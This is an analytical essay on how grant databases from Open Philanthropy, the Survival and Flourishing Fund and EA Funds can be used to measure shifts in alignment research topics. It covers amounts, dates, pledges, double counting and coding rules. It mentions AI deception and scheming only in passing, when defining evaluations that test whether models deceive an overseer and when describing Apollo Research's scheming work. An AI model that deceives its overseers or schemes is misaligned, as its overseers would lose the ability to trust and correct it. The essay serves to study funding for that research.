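# Grant Databases as Evidence of Shifts in Alignment Research Topics

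## What public grant records contain and what they leave out

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems, including ones far more capable than today's, act as their developers and users intend. Philanthropists fund much of the work done outside AI companies, and several publish lists of their grants. A grant record is one row in such a list, usually containing the recipient, the amount, the date and a few words about the grant's purpose.

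Readers who want to know where the field is heading use the lists because funders commit money before the research is done. Papers follow months or years later, if at all. Grants also have dollar amounts, so readers can compare how much funding different topics receive, which a count of papers does not show. The usual measure is topic share, the fraction of a funder's money in a period that goes to one research agenda (a line of research with its own problem and methods). If an agenda's topic share doubles in two years, the funder may have come to think more highly of it, or may have paid several years of one group's budget at once.

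Evaluations are tests and benchmarks that measure what AI systems can do, such as help with a cyberattack, or what they tend to do, such as deceive an overseer. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Agent foundations is the mathematical and conceptual study of what a goal-directed agent is and how it reasons, often done without running a model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has long been the best-known organization in this area. Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. One approach, factored cognition, breaks a hard question into small parts that different people or models can answer independently. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley works on machines that begin uncertain about what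 people want and learn it from people's behaviour.

Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, name evaluations, interpretability and scalable oversight, but not agent foundations, among the work that Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, finds valuable. They also list policy, journalism and training programmes, so a funder's "AI safety" money covers much that isn't alignment research.

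### Three lists and a change of name

For most of its history, Open Philanthropy worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and chose its grants. Open Philanthropy's old central database had five fields (title, organisation, focus area, amount, date), and anyone could download it as a spreadsheet. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants* is a copy. The focus areas were broad: "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" included a hackathon prize and a project on chip export controls as well as technical research. A reader filtering by that focus area would also miss an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin titled "AI Safety Research", which was listed under "Global Catastrophic Risks".

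On 18 November 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), its programs became funds that other donors can join, each with its own set of featured grants in place of "one centralized database". Although "featured" suggests a selection, Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* describes one database per fund, covering the vast majority of the grants that the fund has ever made. Most of the older records should therefore have survived the move, but a reader who wants to see grants across all the funds now has to combine several databases.

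The loss of descriptions matters more. From 2012 to mid-2025 the organisation published a page with a brief summary for most grants, and its publishing policy presents those summaries as a finished series. This does not quite agree with Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* for grantees, which promises a broad outline of purpose and rationale for every grant by default. Mid-2025 may therefore be a break in the series for anyone who sorts grants by their descriptions.

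The Survival and Flourishing Fund mostly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It recommends grants through the S-Process and a separate Initiative Committee. In the S-Process, evaluators estimate the value of giving each applicant successive sums, and software turns the estimates into grant amounts. A single table on a web page lists the fund's recommendations from 2019 to 2026. The table gives the name of each round but no dates, so a reader can place a row from 2022 only within a half-year and a row from the main 2025 round only within the year. It also has columns for the donor and the receiving charity, which Open Philanthropy's database lacked. The receiving charity is the legal body that takes the money for a project, and it often does none of the work.

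The Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing down according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*, made small grants, many of them to individuals. Its money came from private donors and larger funders, including Open Philanthropy. In *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), its managers describe choosing grants through independent voting and discussion, after which the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, ran checks on each recipient. EA Funds' downloadable *Grants Database* covers 1,591 grants made by this fund and its sister funds between 2017 and 2025. Because the sister funds pay for causes such as animal welfare, the data needs filtering by fund first. Rows can be specific about a person's plans. For instance, EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) lists $60,000 to Adam Shimi for a year of independent alignment research.

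| List | Fields | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, old database | Title, organisation, focus area, amount, date | "Timaeus — Operating Expenses"; Timaeus Research; Potential Risks from Advanced AI; $1,557,000; 2025 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Round, source, organisation, amount, receiving charity, purpose | SFF-2025; Jaan Tallinn; Timaeus Research; $70,000 plus a $206,000 matching pledge; Timaeus Research Inc.; general support |
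| EA Funds | Fund, date, grantee, amount, description | Long-Term Future Fund; May 2021; Adam Shimi; $60,000; independent research in AI alignment for a year |

Timaeus studies how structure forms inside neural networks as they train, which makes it an interpretability group. Neither of its rows contains the word.

### How much money the lists cover

An independent compiler of the funders' grant data estimated in January 2025 that AI safety had received about $111.2 million in 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million and the Long-Term Future Fund $4 million, so these three funders' lists account for about 73% of the estimate. Most of the remainder came from the US National Science Foundation ($10 million) and a grant programme at OpenAI ($9.9 million).

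The compiler defines AI safety as research on reducing risks from advanced AI, such as existential risks, and excludes work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and the labour market. This definition is narrower than everyday usage but broader than alignment, since the compiler's examples of funded groups include the Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy institute.

The figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund is probably too low. The compiler started from a total of $19.86 million for all the fund's 2024 grants, but that matches the sum of just the 80 rows of the main SFF-2024 round in the fund's list ($19,856,756). The list also contains 28 rows from the Initiative Committee in 2024, which add up to $16.6 million, and a separate round for chip hardware worth $4.1 million. Not all of that is AI safety (the committee gave $1 million to the foundation behind the messaging app Signal),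 but some of it clearly is. The largest row is $4 million to Mila, a research institute in Montreal, for a programme called Safe AI for Humanity. Including the committee's rows roughly doubles the fund's total for the year.

All these numbers are a historical baseline, since giving grew steeply in 2026, partly through funders without public lists.

### What the amount and the date refer to

The amount in a grant record is normally what the funder decided to give, which may differ from what it later paid. The difference hardly matters at Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy's successor. It approves grants conditionally until its outside funding partners agree, and more than 99.5% of those grants have been paid. The gap was wider at the Long-Term Future Fund. In a report on 327 paid grants, Bergal, Zhang and colleagues say the fund recommended $13.0 million and paid $12.16 million, a shortfall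 of 6.5%.

Matching pledges, which are paid only if the recipient raises money from other donors, can create a much larger gap. In its 2025 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $10,000 outright for Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, plus a matching pledge of $1,123,000. For MIRI, it recommended no outright grant and a matching pledge of $1,607,000. The table doesn't show whether the recipients raised the matching money. Palisade's 2025 award could therefore be anywhere from $10,000 to $1,133,000, and any topic share calculated from it is uncertain for the same reason.

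Grant amounts can also change after the award. Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support — Situational Awareness Research*, an outside copy of an Open Philanthropy record, lists $408,971 in the text and $444,000 in the heading for the same project. According to a note, the funder's last update was in September 2025. So two people who download a list a year apart can get different totals for the same past year without either making a mistake.

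A funder may make a grant even as it ends its support, so a positive amount does not always mean growing interest. Open Philanthropy described one award to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, as an "exit grant" that would cover about a year of operations. In a chart of spending by year, this award looks like continued support, and the drop appears only later.

Grants also take time to appear in public records. Coefficient Giving typically publishes them within a few months, though it sometimes waits until the grantee has made an announcement. *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages*, from when the organization was called Open Philanthropy, also mentioned delays from a backlog. The last few months of any series will therefore tend to show too few grants. A decline that appears only in those months is weak evidence of a real change, and downloading the list again later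 would show whether it persists.

### What the purpose names

General support is money that an organisation may spend on anything it does. Nearly every grant in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list is for general support. Open Philanthropy's grant titles are more mixed, and those that name a specific purpose can mislead because the grants may be small. In 2025 Open Philanthropy gave Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, $70,000 to improve FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. It also gave Epoch $4,132,488 in general support, 59 times as much. A search for "benchmark" finds only the first grant, although some of the second may well have paid for benchmarks too.

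A grant's stated purpose can be too broad to show which research agenda it funded. Open Philanthropy gave Adam Jermyn $19,231 for "independent technical research on AI alignment", which could describe work on almost any agenda in the field. To code such a grant, meaning to assign it to one or more agendas, a reader needs written rules and has to look up what the recipient worked on at the time.

Some rows do name their topic, because the funder chose it in advance and issued a request for proposals, a public call for applications on that topic. Berger and Oehlsen point to one such request, of $40 million, for technical AI safety research. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge in America — Data Science Benchmark* reproduces the entry for a typical grant of $517,693 over two years to test how well AI agents do data science, with a note that the money came through a call for benchmarks of agents on real-world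 tasks. Grants from such a call are easy to code, but they are not independent of one another. Twenty benchmark grants from a single call are good evidence that the funder wanted benchmarks when it wrote the call, and rather poor evidence that twenty research groups turned to benchmarks of their own accord.

### Grants that never reach the lists

Open Philanthropy published almost all its grants. It said it withheld the others to keep grantees safe under hostile governments, to prevent opponents from using the information against work on contentious political issues, and to protect the privacy of grantees who asked for it. The second reason is the most likely to distort a topic's share of grants, because it applies to lobbying and policy far more than to interpretability. The missing grants probably make technical research look like a larger part of the whole than it was, but outsiders can't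 tell by how much.

Public records also contain little detail about many grants to individuals. Starting in 2023, Open Philanthropy left most individuals' names off its grant pages and removed some names from older ones, though it kept the amount and focus area. It also merged similar grants into single entries. For example, *AI Funding for Individuals — Work and Study Support* lists $113,372 for an unstated number of people. Grants listed without a name or a project can't be coded by research topic.

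Bergal and colleagues report that 52 Long-Term Future Fund grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. If all that money is included in the $12.16 million paid, it is 11.6% of the total (1.41 ÷ 12.16). Those grants could easily hide a change of a few percentage points in a topic's share from one period to the next. EA Funds could also refer applicants to private donors who required no public reporting, and such grants would not appear in its database.

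### Regrants and double counting

Some grants are regrants, which is money that one funder gives to another. If both funders publish lists, adding the lists together counts that money twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $675,000 and $1,417,000 for the Long-Term Future Fund in its first and second rounds of 2021, and $692,000 in its second round of 2023, for a total of $2,784,000. When the Long-Term Future Fund spent that money, the same dollars appeared again in its own list under the names of the people it paid.

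Open Philanthropy also supported the Long-Term Future Fund, with about $3.1 million in 2023 by the compiler's figures. Together with the $692,000, that makes $3.79 million from other grantmakers in a year when the fund granted $6.67 million. Adding the three lists without a correction could count up to 57% of the fund's grants for that year twice (3.79 ÷ 6.67). The true share may be lower, because a fund can receive money in one year and spend it in the next.

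The usual way to avoid counting regranted money twice is to delete the upstream row and keep the downstream ones, which at least list a purpose. The compiler did this for Open Philanthropy's payments to the Long-Term Future Fund, but it works less well elsewhere. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, an offshoot of the Long-Term Future Fund that has announced no grants on its website, so deleting that row would remove the money from the public record. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also recommended two general support grants, of $522,000 and $700,000, for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. That money may have paid salaries, in which case there is no downstream row.

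Overlap between databases causes the same problem on a larger scale. Good Ventures' downloadable database includes grants recommended by Open Philanthropy, which also appear in Open Philanthropy's own database. Overlap from joint programmes is harder to spot. For example, Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million that the National Science Foundation planned to spend on AI safety over 2023 and 2024.

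Finally, classifying grants by receiving charity can put money under the wrong research agenda, even when every dollar appears only once. In its second round of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed $341,000 ($162,000 + $179,000) for AI Impacts, a project that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do, with MIRI as the receiving charity. A reader who sorted the table by receiving charity would credit the whole sum to MIRI, the best-known name in agent foundations.

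## Sorting general-support grants by topic: the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Of the three main lists, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's is the hardest to sort by research agenda, because nearly every grant is for general support. The amounts also need careful interpretation, because the unusual procedure that sets them can increase a topic's funding even if nobody has changed their mind about it.

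### How the S-process sets an amount

The Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates grants through its S-process, in which the S stands for "simulation". Jaan Tallinn chooses a panel of evaluators, whom the fund calls recommenders, and groups apply for money. To be sure of consideration, an applicant needs a speculation grant, an advance that one of several trusted individuals can approve quickly. The fund reports that over 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had received one.

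Each recommender then estimates how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. In earlier rounds they used three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount of funding at which a further dollar would be worth nothing, and the curvature of the line between the two. The recommenders discuss their estimates over several meetings and revise them. The funder likewise states how much he values letting each recommender direct another dollar.

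An algorithm allocates the money in small steps, typically of $1,000. At each step, it finds the recommender whom the funder currently values most, credits the money to the applicant whom that recommender currently values most, and lowers both values. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes this as recommenders taking turns. The funder can adjust the results before they become final.

Suppose a funder has $100,000 to split between an interpretability group and an evaluations group. Recommender A values the first dollar to interpretability at 10 and the first dollar to evaluations at 4. Recommender B values them at 0 and 8. Each value falls linearly, reaching zero when the group has received $100,000. If each recommender directs half the money, A gives $50,000 to interpretability and B gives $50,000 to evaluations. Now suppose the funder comes to trust A more and splits the money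 70 to 30. A still gives everything to interpretability, because even the last dollar there is worth 3 to A (10 × 0.3), while a dollar to evaluations, which already has B's $30,000, is worth 2.8 (4 × 0.7). Interpretability's share rises from 50% to 70% even though neither recommender has changed an estimate.

Something like this may have happened between 2024 and 2025. Both rounds had a Main Track with six recommenders and two specialised tracks with three each, one on AI and fairness and the other on AI and freedom. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $3.29 million for the Freedom Track out of $19.01 million recommended, or 17%. The Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $13.99 million for the track out of $34.33 million, or 41%, compared with an advance estimate of $2 million to $4 million for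 the track. None of the Main Track recommenders who agreed to be named served in both years.

Using the tracks as topics would be a mistake because recommenders can fund applications from any track. Applications aimed at freedom alone received only $1.11 million in 2025.

The process favours a project that one recommender is excited about over one that everybody mildly likes. Even so, two groups with similar totals can have very different support. Principles of Intelligence, a research fellowship programme better known as PIBBSS, got $1,002,000 of its $1,014,000 in 2025 from the Freedom Track's three recommenders. FAR AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, got $676,000 of its $919,000 from a simulated recommender, whose estimates are the average of all the real ones, so most of that award reflects broad moderate approval.

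Applicants also influence the amounts. Additional money stays valuable to a group that can credibly use $2 million well past the point where it would have no value to a group that asks for $200,000, so a panel equally enthusiastic about both would give the first group more. For example, a large evaluations team with a computing bill would receive much more than a three-person theory group that the panel rated equally highly.

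### From causes to research agendas

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, any words after "General support" mostly repeat the name of a group that receives its money through another charity, as in "General support of AI Safety Camp". A few of the 2026 rows, mainly for companies, are more informative. Apollo Research's entry is for "AI scheming and governance work", where scheming means that a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. But that purpose covers two topics, and the entry doesn't show how the $315,000 ($9,000 + $306,000) is divided between them.

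Sorting by broad cause is still possible. One reader checked the websites of all 89 organisations that shared the $34.33 million in the 2025 round and assigned each to one or two causes. The minimum total for a cause counts only grants to organisations that clearly work mainly on it. The maximum adds the full grant to every organisation that has it as one of two causes.

| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Average |
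|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.17 million | $30.62 million | $29.40 million |
| Biosecurity | $2.25 million | $2.88 million | $2.57 million |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.03 million | $0.29 million | $0.16 million |
| Everything else | $1.32 million | $2.89 million | $2.11 million |

The averages add up to $34.23 million, about $0.1 million less than the fund's own total. The minimums add up to $31.78 million, which leaves $2.46 million, or 7% of the money, for organisations with two causes. AI's share is therefore between 82% (28.17 ÷ 34.23) and 89% (30.62 ÷ 34.23), unless some of the websites are misleading. Averaging the two bounds splits each two-cause organisation's money equally between its causes.

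The same reader thought that the fund had moved towards AI over the years, but hadn't sorted earlier rounds in the same depth, so the trend is an impression. The reader also considered only the organisations' last two years of work, since many former grantees had recently turned to AI. That makes sense for a single round, but to measure a trend, someone would have to sort each earlier round by the two years of work before it. Otherwise, a group's 2022 grant would count as AI because of what the group did in 2025.

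Sorting by research agenda rather than by cause widens the bounds, because a group that fits within one cause may work on several agendas. Timaeus is an interpretability group, so its $276,000 in 2025 can serve as a minimum for interpretability. FAR AI ($919,000) and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers ($289,000), do some interpretability alongside much other work. Adding just these two raises the maximum to $1,484,000, which is 5.4 times the minimum, compared with 1.09 times for AI as a whole.

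Looking up a group that works on several topics does not always show which of them a grant funded. ALTER (2026), an Israeli nonprofit, describes its main focus as AI policy and standards, with less work on biosecurity, the philosophy of AI and public health. It also employs Vanessa Kosoy, whose mathematical research group, CORAL, has separate funding. The 2025 round includes $82,000 for ALTER and $140,000 for CORAL. ALTER's account suggests that none of the $82,000 paid for Kosoy's theory, but it describes the arrangement in 2026, a year after the grant.

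### The Alignment Research Center

Three rows for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, show how much can depend on these choices. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, founded ARC in 2021 to do theoretical alignment research. ARC later added a team, ARC Evals, that tested what AI models could do. The team announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and that December it became a separate nonprofit, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), according to METR's *Updates*.

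The fund recommended $2,179,000 for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in the second round of 2022, $3,247,000 for "Alignment Research Center (Evals Team)" in the first round of 2023, and $197,000 for ARC in 2024. All three rows list ARC as the receiving charity. A reader who sorts by that column and knows ARC for its theoretical work will conclude that theoretical alignment lost nearly all its funding.

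| How the reader assigns the money to theory | Two earlier rounds | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything that ARC received | $5,426,000 | $197,000 | −96% |
| By team, with the whole 2022 row as theory | $2,179,000 | $197,000 | −91% |
| By team, with none of the 2022 row as theory | $0 | $197,000 | A rise from nothing |

The 2022 row does not specify a team, and both teams existed by then, so theory may have received any amount from $0 to $2,179,000. The 2024 figure is within that range, so theory funding may have dropped steeply or risen, and the record does not justify reporting either. To establish a drop, the later maximum would have to be below the earlier minimum.

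The evaluations team received at least $3,247,000 across the two earlier rounds and, as METR, $204,000 in 2024, a fall of at least 94% (1 − 204 ÷ 3,247). Evaluations was therefore the one agenda that certainly lost money at this fund, and sorting the grants by receiving charity would have missed it.

I would be wrong, however, to treat even this fall as a verdict on evaluations.

On 9 October 2024, during the half-year in which the fund's round took place, METR announced new support from the Audacious Project, a programme that pools large donations. The fund's recommenders estimate how useful the next dollar would be to a group, and it is less useful to a group that has other money. Open Philanthropy's evaluation grants were also rising that year. The fund's awards to METR later grew to $548,000 in 2025 and $2,201,000 in 2026, mostly as matching pledges. In August 2026, METR reported about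 $71 million in commitments over six months, about 32 times the fund's award for that year.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) paused hiring for its theory team in January 2024, so it may have needed less money, which could explain its small award that year. But it kept its research agenda. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, back as executive director, expects the centre to grow rapidly while it looks for mechanistic explanations of how neural networks behave.

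Sorting grants by receiving charity can also make it look as if the fund supported work that it didn't. From 2021 to 2023, MIRI received $1,190,000 on behalf of AI Impacts ($303,000 + $546,000 + $341,000), but the fund recommended nothing for MIRI's own work in those years.

### Rules for coding the grants

The ARC rows suggest that each team in each round should be coded as one unit, regardless of which charity receives the money. When two donors contribute to the same row, their amounts should be added together to study topics but kept separate to study donors.

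A coder then needs a codebook that defines each agenda, gives examples of what falls inside and outside it, and settles ambiguous cases in advance. ARC is ambiguous because it describes its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets a specification). Coders could reasonably classify that as interpretability or theory. If they decide again each year, ARC's funding may move between the two categories even though its research stays the same.

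A 2025 review of technical AI safety work by the research consultancy Arb Research comes with a spreadsheet and could supply a first set of categories. Arb concedes that the review mostly captures work that can already be written up as a paper. A codebook built on it would probably suit established agendas better than early, speculative ones, leaving many grants for the latter coded as "other".

The codebook should also say which evidence counts and what period it should come from. Coders can use archived web pages and papers from the application period or from a fixed window, such as the two years before the award. For example, MIRI turned to policy and public communication around 2023 and 2024, so its current website is a poor guide to its work in 2020, when the fund recommended $883,000 for it.

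Coders need a rule for splitting grants to groups with several agendas. They can assign all the money to the largest agenda, divide it equally, or divide it in proportion to staff or papers. Each rule produces a single figure, which is convenient but can be misleading. Splitting ARC's 2022 row equally would assign $1,089,500 to theory and show a fall of 82% by 2024 (1 − 197 ÷ 1,089.5), but nothing in the record supports an equal split. Publishing the minimum and maximum alongside any such estimate is safer.

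Coders will be unable to classify some rows, and those belong in an "unknown" class that stays in the total. Dropping them means assuming that the unclassified money is split among topics in the same way as the rest. If 25% of a year's money is unknown and interpretability's share appears to rise by five percentage points, the rise could easily be due to which groups happened to have informative websites.

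AI's share of the fund's grants can fall when the fund gives more to other causes, even if AI funding stays the same. In 2026 the fund added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, with an estimated $2 million to $4 million each. If the 2025 round had included another $9 million for such causes, AI's share would have been 68% (29.40 ÷ 43.23) instead of 86%. For tracking alignment agendas, shares of alignment money, or at least of AI money, are more useful than shares of all grants.

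### Checking the coders

Two people should code the same grants separately, before they discuss them. The share of grants on which they agree overstates how well the codebook works, because they would agree on some by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two people code 100 grants and agree on 80. One labels 50 as interpretability, 30 as evaluations and 20 as other. The second person's counts are 60, 20 and 20. If they had assigned those labels at random, they would have agreed on 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.40 of the grants. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.40) ÷ (1 − 0.40) = 0.67, or two-thirds of the agreement that was possible beyond chance. Many researchers would accept that value, though the usual cut-offs are conventions. A low value is often most useful for finding the definitions that need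 rewriting.

Kappa counts every grant equally, which is a weakness here. The eight largest awards of 2025 add up to $11.26 million, a third of the round. Two coders could disagree on only those eight and agree on the other 81 organisations, giving an agreement rate of 91% even though they disagreed about a third of the money. Coders should also report the total value of the grants they classify differently.

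A language model can do the same coding quickly, which saves considerable time on a list as long as EA Funds' 1,591 grants. It should work from the codebook and dated documents about each group, quote the passage that supports each label, and be allowed to answer "unknown". Given only a group's name, a model may code a 2022 grant using information about the group from later years. People should then code a random sample without seeing the model's labels, plus all the largest grants. They should compare the model's agreement with each person to the people's agreement with each other. A second model is a weaker check, since models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes.

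The sample has to cover every year, because an error rate that changes over time looks like a trend. For example, suppose interpretability is truly 20% of grants in each of two years, and the model correctly labels 90% of those grants in both. In the earlier year it wrongly applies the label to 2% of the other grants, and in the later year to 10%, perhaps because more groups have begun to mention interpretability on their websites. The measured share rises from 19.6% (0.90 × 20% + 0.02 × 80%) to 26% (0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 80%). A single accuracy figure for both years would hide the change in the error rate.

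### Recommended, pledged and paid

The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants but does not distribute them itself, so even a carefully coded row records a recommendation rather than a payment. The fund also generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards, so there is no file of final reports to check a general-support row against.

When the fund announced its 2025 results, recipients had already received $6.15 million of the $34.33 million total as speculation grants, and another $18.47 million awaited payment. Matching pledges, which were new that year and still conditional, made up $8.83 million. A further $0.88 million, first awarded as speculation grants, was also subject to matching. The two amounts subject to matching make up 28% of the total (9.71 ÷ 34.33). The round was 81% larger than in 2024 if they are included (34.33 ÷ 19.01) and 30% larger if they are not (24.62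 ÷ 19.01).

Some pledges were harder to collect than others because each recipient chose its own matching rate, between 0.25 and 4. FAR AI chose 0.25 and had to raise $2,876,000 to collect its full $719,000, while the Flourishing Future Foundation chose 3 and needed $90,000 to collect $270,000. To collect all $8.83 million, recipients would have had to raise about $15.4 million from other donors: $9.09 million for the four pledges at 0.25 and $6.34 million for the rest. The last deadlines passed on 30 September 2026, but the fund's table still omits the results. If Timaeus raised nothing, the minimum for interpretability in 2025 drops from $276,000 to $70,000.

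Opting for a pledge also raised an applicant's evaluation, because the algorithm factored in the outside money the pledge might attract. If a group's award grew between 2024 and 2025, that choice may explain part of the increase.

Speculation grants cause a less visible break in the data between the same two years. These advances sometimes exceed the panel's eventual recommendation, and the recipient keeps the advance. In such cases, the fund's main table lists the advance for 2024 but the recommendation for 2025. A laboratory at the Australian National University appears in 2024 with $480,000, although the panel recommended $32,000. The Center for AI Safety appears in 2025 with $289,000, although it had received an advance of $433,911. The discrepancies total only $0.59 million in 2025, but they can make a single group's funding appear to rise when it fell, or fall when it rose.

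The second round of 2023 has a larger gap. Tallinn was also the main funder of Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that ran at the same time and recommended $9.62 million in grants. The fund's main table includes second instalments of some Lightspeed grants but leaves out the first. It lists $464,000 for FAR AI, while the announcement of the round lists $876,577 ($472,577 + $404,000). Many of the smaller Lightspeed grants are missing, including seven, worth $412,600 in total, that a coder could easily have classified by topic because they have "interpretability" in their names.

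## Open Philanthropy's 2024 rise in evaluation grants

Open Philanthropy's grant titles often name a project, so its list is easier to sort by research agenda than the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. Tom Barnes spent a few hours sorting it in October 2024. He reported in *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (2024) that evaluations had come to make up most of the funder's technical grants, while money for all other technical work had fallen by about four-fifths in two years.

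### Barnes's count

Barnes downloaded the list, kept the rows under "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" and excluded the policy grants. Barnes then sorted the remaining grants into categories such as evaluations, interpretability and field-building (recruiting and training researchers), using "multiple" or "other" for grants that didn't fit one of these. Barnes relied mostly on the grants' names, looked further only occasionally, and warned readers to expect errors. Having a second person label the same grants and measuring agreement with kappa would show how much the results depend on one reader's judgement.

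By this count Open Philanthropy had made $28 million of technical grants so far in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. The totals without evaluations were:

| Year | Technical grants, excluding evaluations | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $62,089,504 | |
| 2023 | $43,417,089 | −30% |
| 2024 (projected) | $10,808,390 | −75% |

If 68% of $28 million went to evaluations, the other 32% is about $9 million over ten months, or $10.8 million a year (9.0 × 12 ÷ 10). That is 82.6% less than in 2022 (1 − 10,808,390 ÷ 62,089,504). The projection assumes that grants arrive evenly through the year and that the list was complete up to the day Barnes downloaded it.

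Barnes also divided the grants into "direct" work, such as interpretability and robustness, and "investment", such as training and evaluations, whose benefits come later, if at all. Most of the money went to investment. Barnes concluded that very few of the grants aimed directly at making AI systems aligned, controllable or safe.

### What the evaluation grants paid for

Most of the evaluation grants came from a single request for proposals. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy asked for benchmarks of AI agents, which are language models that can take actions through software such as a web browser. Experts disagreed about whether such agents would soon outperform people at almost every job, and existing benchmarks could not settle the question because they mostly consisted of self-contained questions. Open Philanthropy wanted tasks from real professions, the hardest of which would take an expert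 several hours. It expected to pay $0.3 million to $3 million per project, and closed the call in July 2024 after funding $25 million. A companion call, for other research on the real-world effects of language models, closed after funding $2 million, according to Coefficient Giving.

The benchmark call excluded tests of whether models refuse harmful requests and tests of their values or alignment. The "evaluations" in Barnes's 2024 figure therefore mostly measure what AI agents can do rather than what they tend to do.

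This bears on whether the money was well spent. Barnes worried that evaluations would tell people when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them or prompting anyone to act. Max Nadeau, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, replied that showing what models can do and how fast they are improving could persuade people to invest in safeguards that take money and effort. Open Philanthropy's 2025 *Request for Proposals* for better capability evaluations reports that British and American government institutes ran some of the funded benchmarks on new models before release. This gives Nadeau's argument some support, but a test result that led a company to add a safeguard would be much stronger evidence.

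Some readers also doubted that all of the grants counted as safety work. Two grants, $1,045,620 to Princeton University and $547,452 to Carnegie Mellon University, went to professors who also develop AI agents. Open Philanthropy had considered the risk that benchmarks would speed up dangerous AI and judged that the benefits were larger. When grants are classified by topic, these belong under evaluations because that is the work they funded. Whether to include them in a total for alignment research is a separate decision that affects two-thirds of the 2024 money.

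### What the filter and the names miss

One commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy paid for much of its technical training through another focus area, "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which Barnes's filter removed. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* describes a typical grant from January 2025, which gave about $1.04 million to a programme that teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want to do alignment work. The grant followed earlier support in July 2024.

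Grants aren't sorted consistently between the two focus areas. Around the start of 2025, Open Philanthropy listed a $140,382 grant for ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps under advanced AI. Good Ventures' database lists a June 2025 grant of $954,911 with the same title under "Global Catastrophic Risks". Barnes's filter would count only the smaller grant.

Adding training grants would lower the share that went to evaluations. If Open Philanthropy had made another $10 million in training grants in the first ten months of 2024, the share would be 50% (19.0 ÷ 38) instead of 68%. Adding them would also strengthen Barnes's complaint about the lack of direct work, because training counts as investment. Their effect on the fall is harder to guess, because they would reduce it only if more technical money moved into the other focus area between 2022 and 2024.

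The total depends heavily on which categories it includes. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and field-building together, six times Barnes's figure.

Ambiguous grant names are a smaller problem. For September 2024, Good Ventures lists $622,167 to the University of Oxford for "LLM Research Replication", which could mean testing whether large language models (LLMs) can replicate research or replicating research about them. Another $130,000 went to ETH Zürich for an "LLM Adversarial Attacks Benchmark", which a coder could file under evaluations or robustness. Together with $30,000 for a group called the Algorithmic Alignment Group, these grants total $782,167, and the share counted as evaluations ranges from zero to 96% depending on how the first two are classified.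 Over a whole year such errors partly cancel out, unless the coder consistently favors one category, as someone who has just learned of a large call for benchmark proposals may well do.

### Grants approved but not yet listed

Nadeau's main correction was that Open Philanthropy had approved some 2024 grants that were not yet on its website. Nadeau called the $28 million a modest underestimate and said it was not directly comparable with the 2022 and 2023 totals, which covered grants that had much longer to appear on the site.

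Before Open Philanthropy published a grant page, its communications team drafted a description and the grant's investigator approved it. A shortage of investigators can therefore slow both grantmaking and the publication of grant pages.

Good Ventures' database can greatly undercount recent months because Good Ventures adds some grants later. When the database held 2,259 grants, it listed only two under advanced AI for June 2025, worth $2.8 million, and neither was for evaluations. By the time it had grown to 2,289 grants, it listed at least 13 for that month, worth $29.2 million. Three of the new ones, worth $16.3 million, had benchmarks or evaluation in their names. Comparing June 2025 with earlier months using the earlier data would have wrongly suggested that AI funding had collapsed and evaluation grants had ended.

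If the same delay had left the list completely empty for the last three of the ten months, the $9 million would represent seven months of grants, or $15.4 million a year (9.0 × 12 ÷ 7). The fall since 2022 would still be 75%, compared with Barnes's 82.6%.

Listing delays also hid some evaluation grants. Grants from the benchmark call already totaled $25 million by late July, but three months later Barnes found only about $19 million for evaluations of every kind. Some of the missing $6 million may have been dated 2023 or coded as something else, but much of it was probably not yet listed. Adding the full $6 million would raise the evaluation share to 74% (25 ÷ 34).

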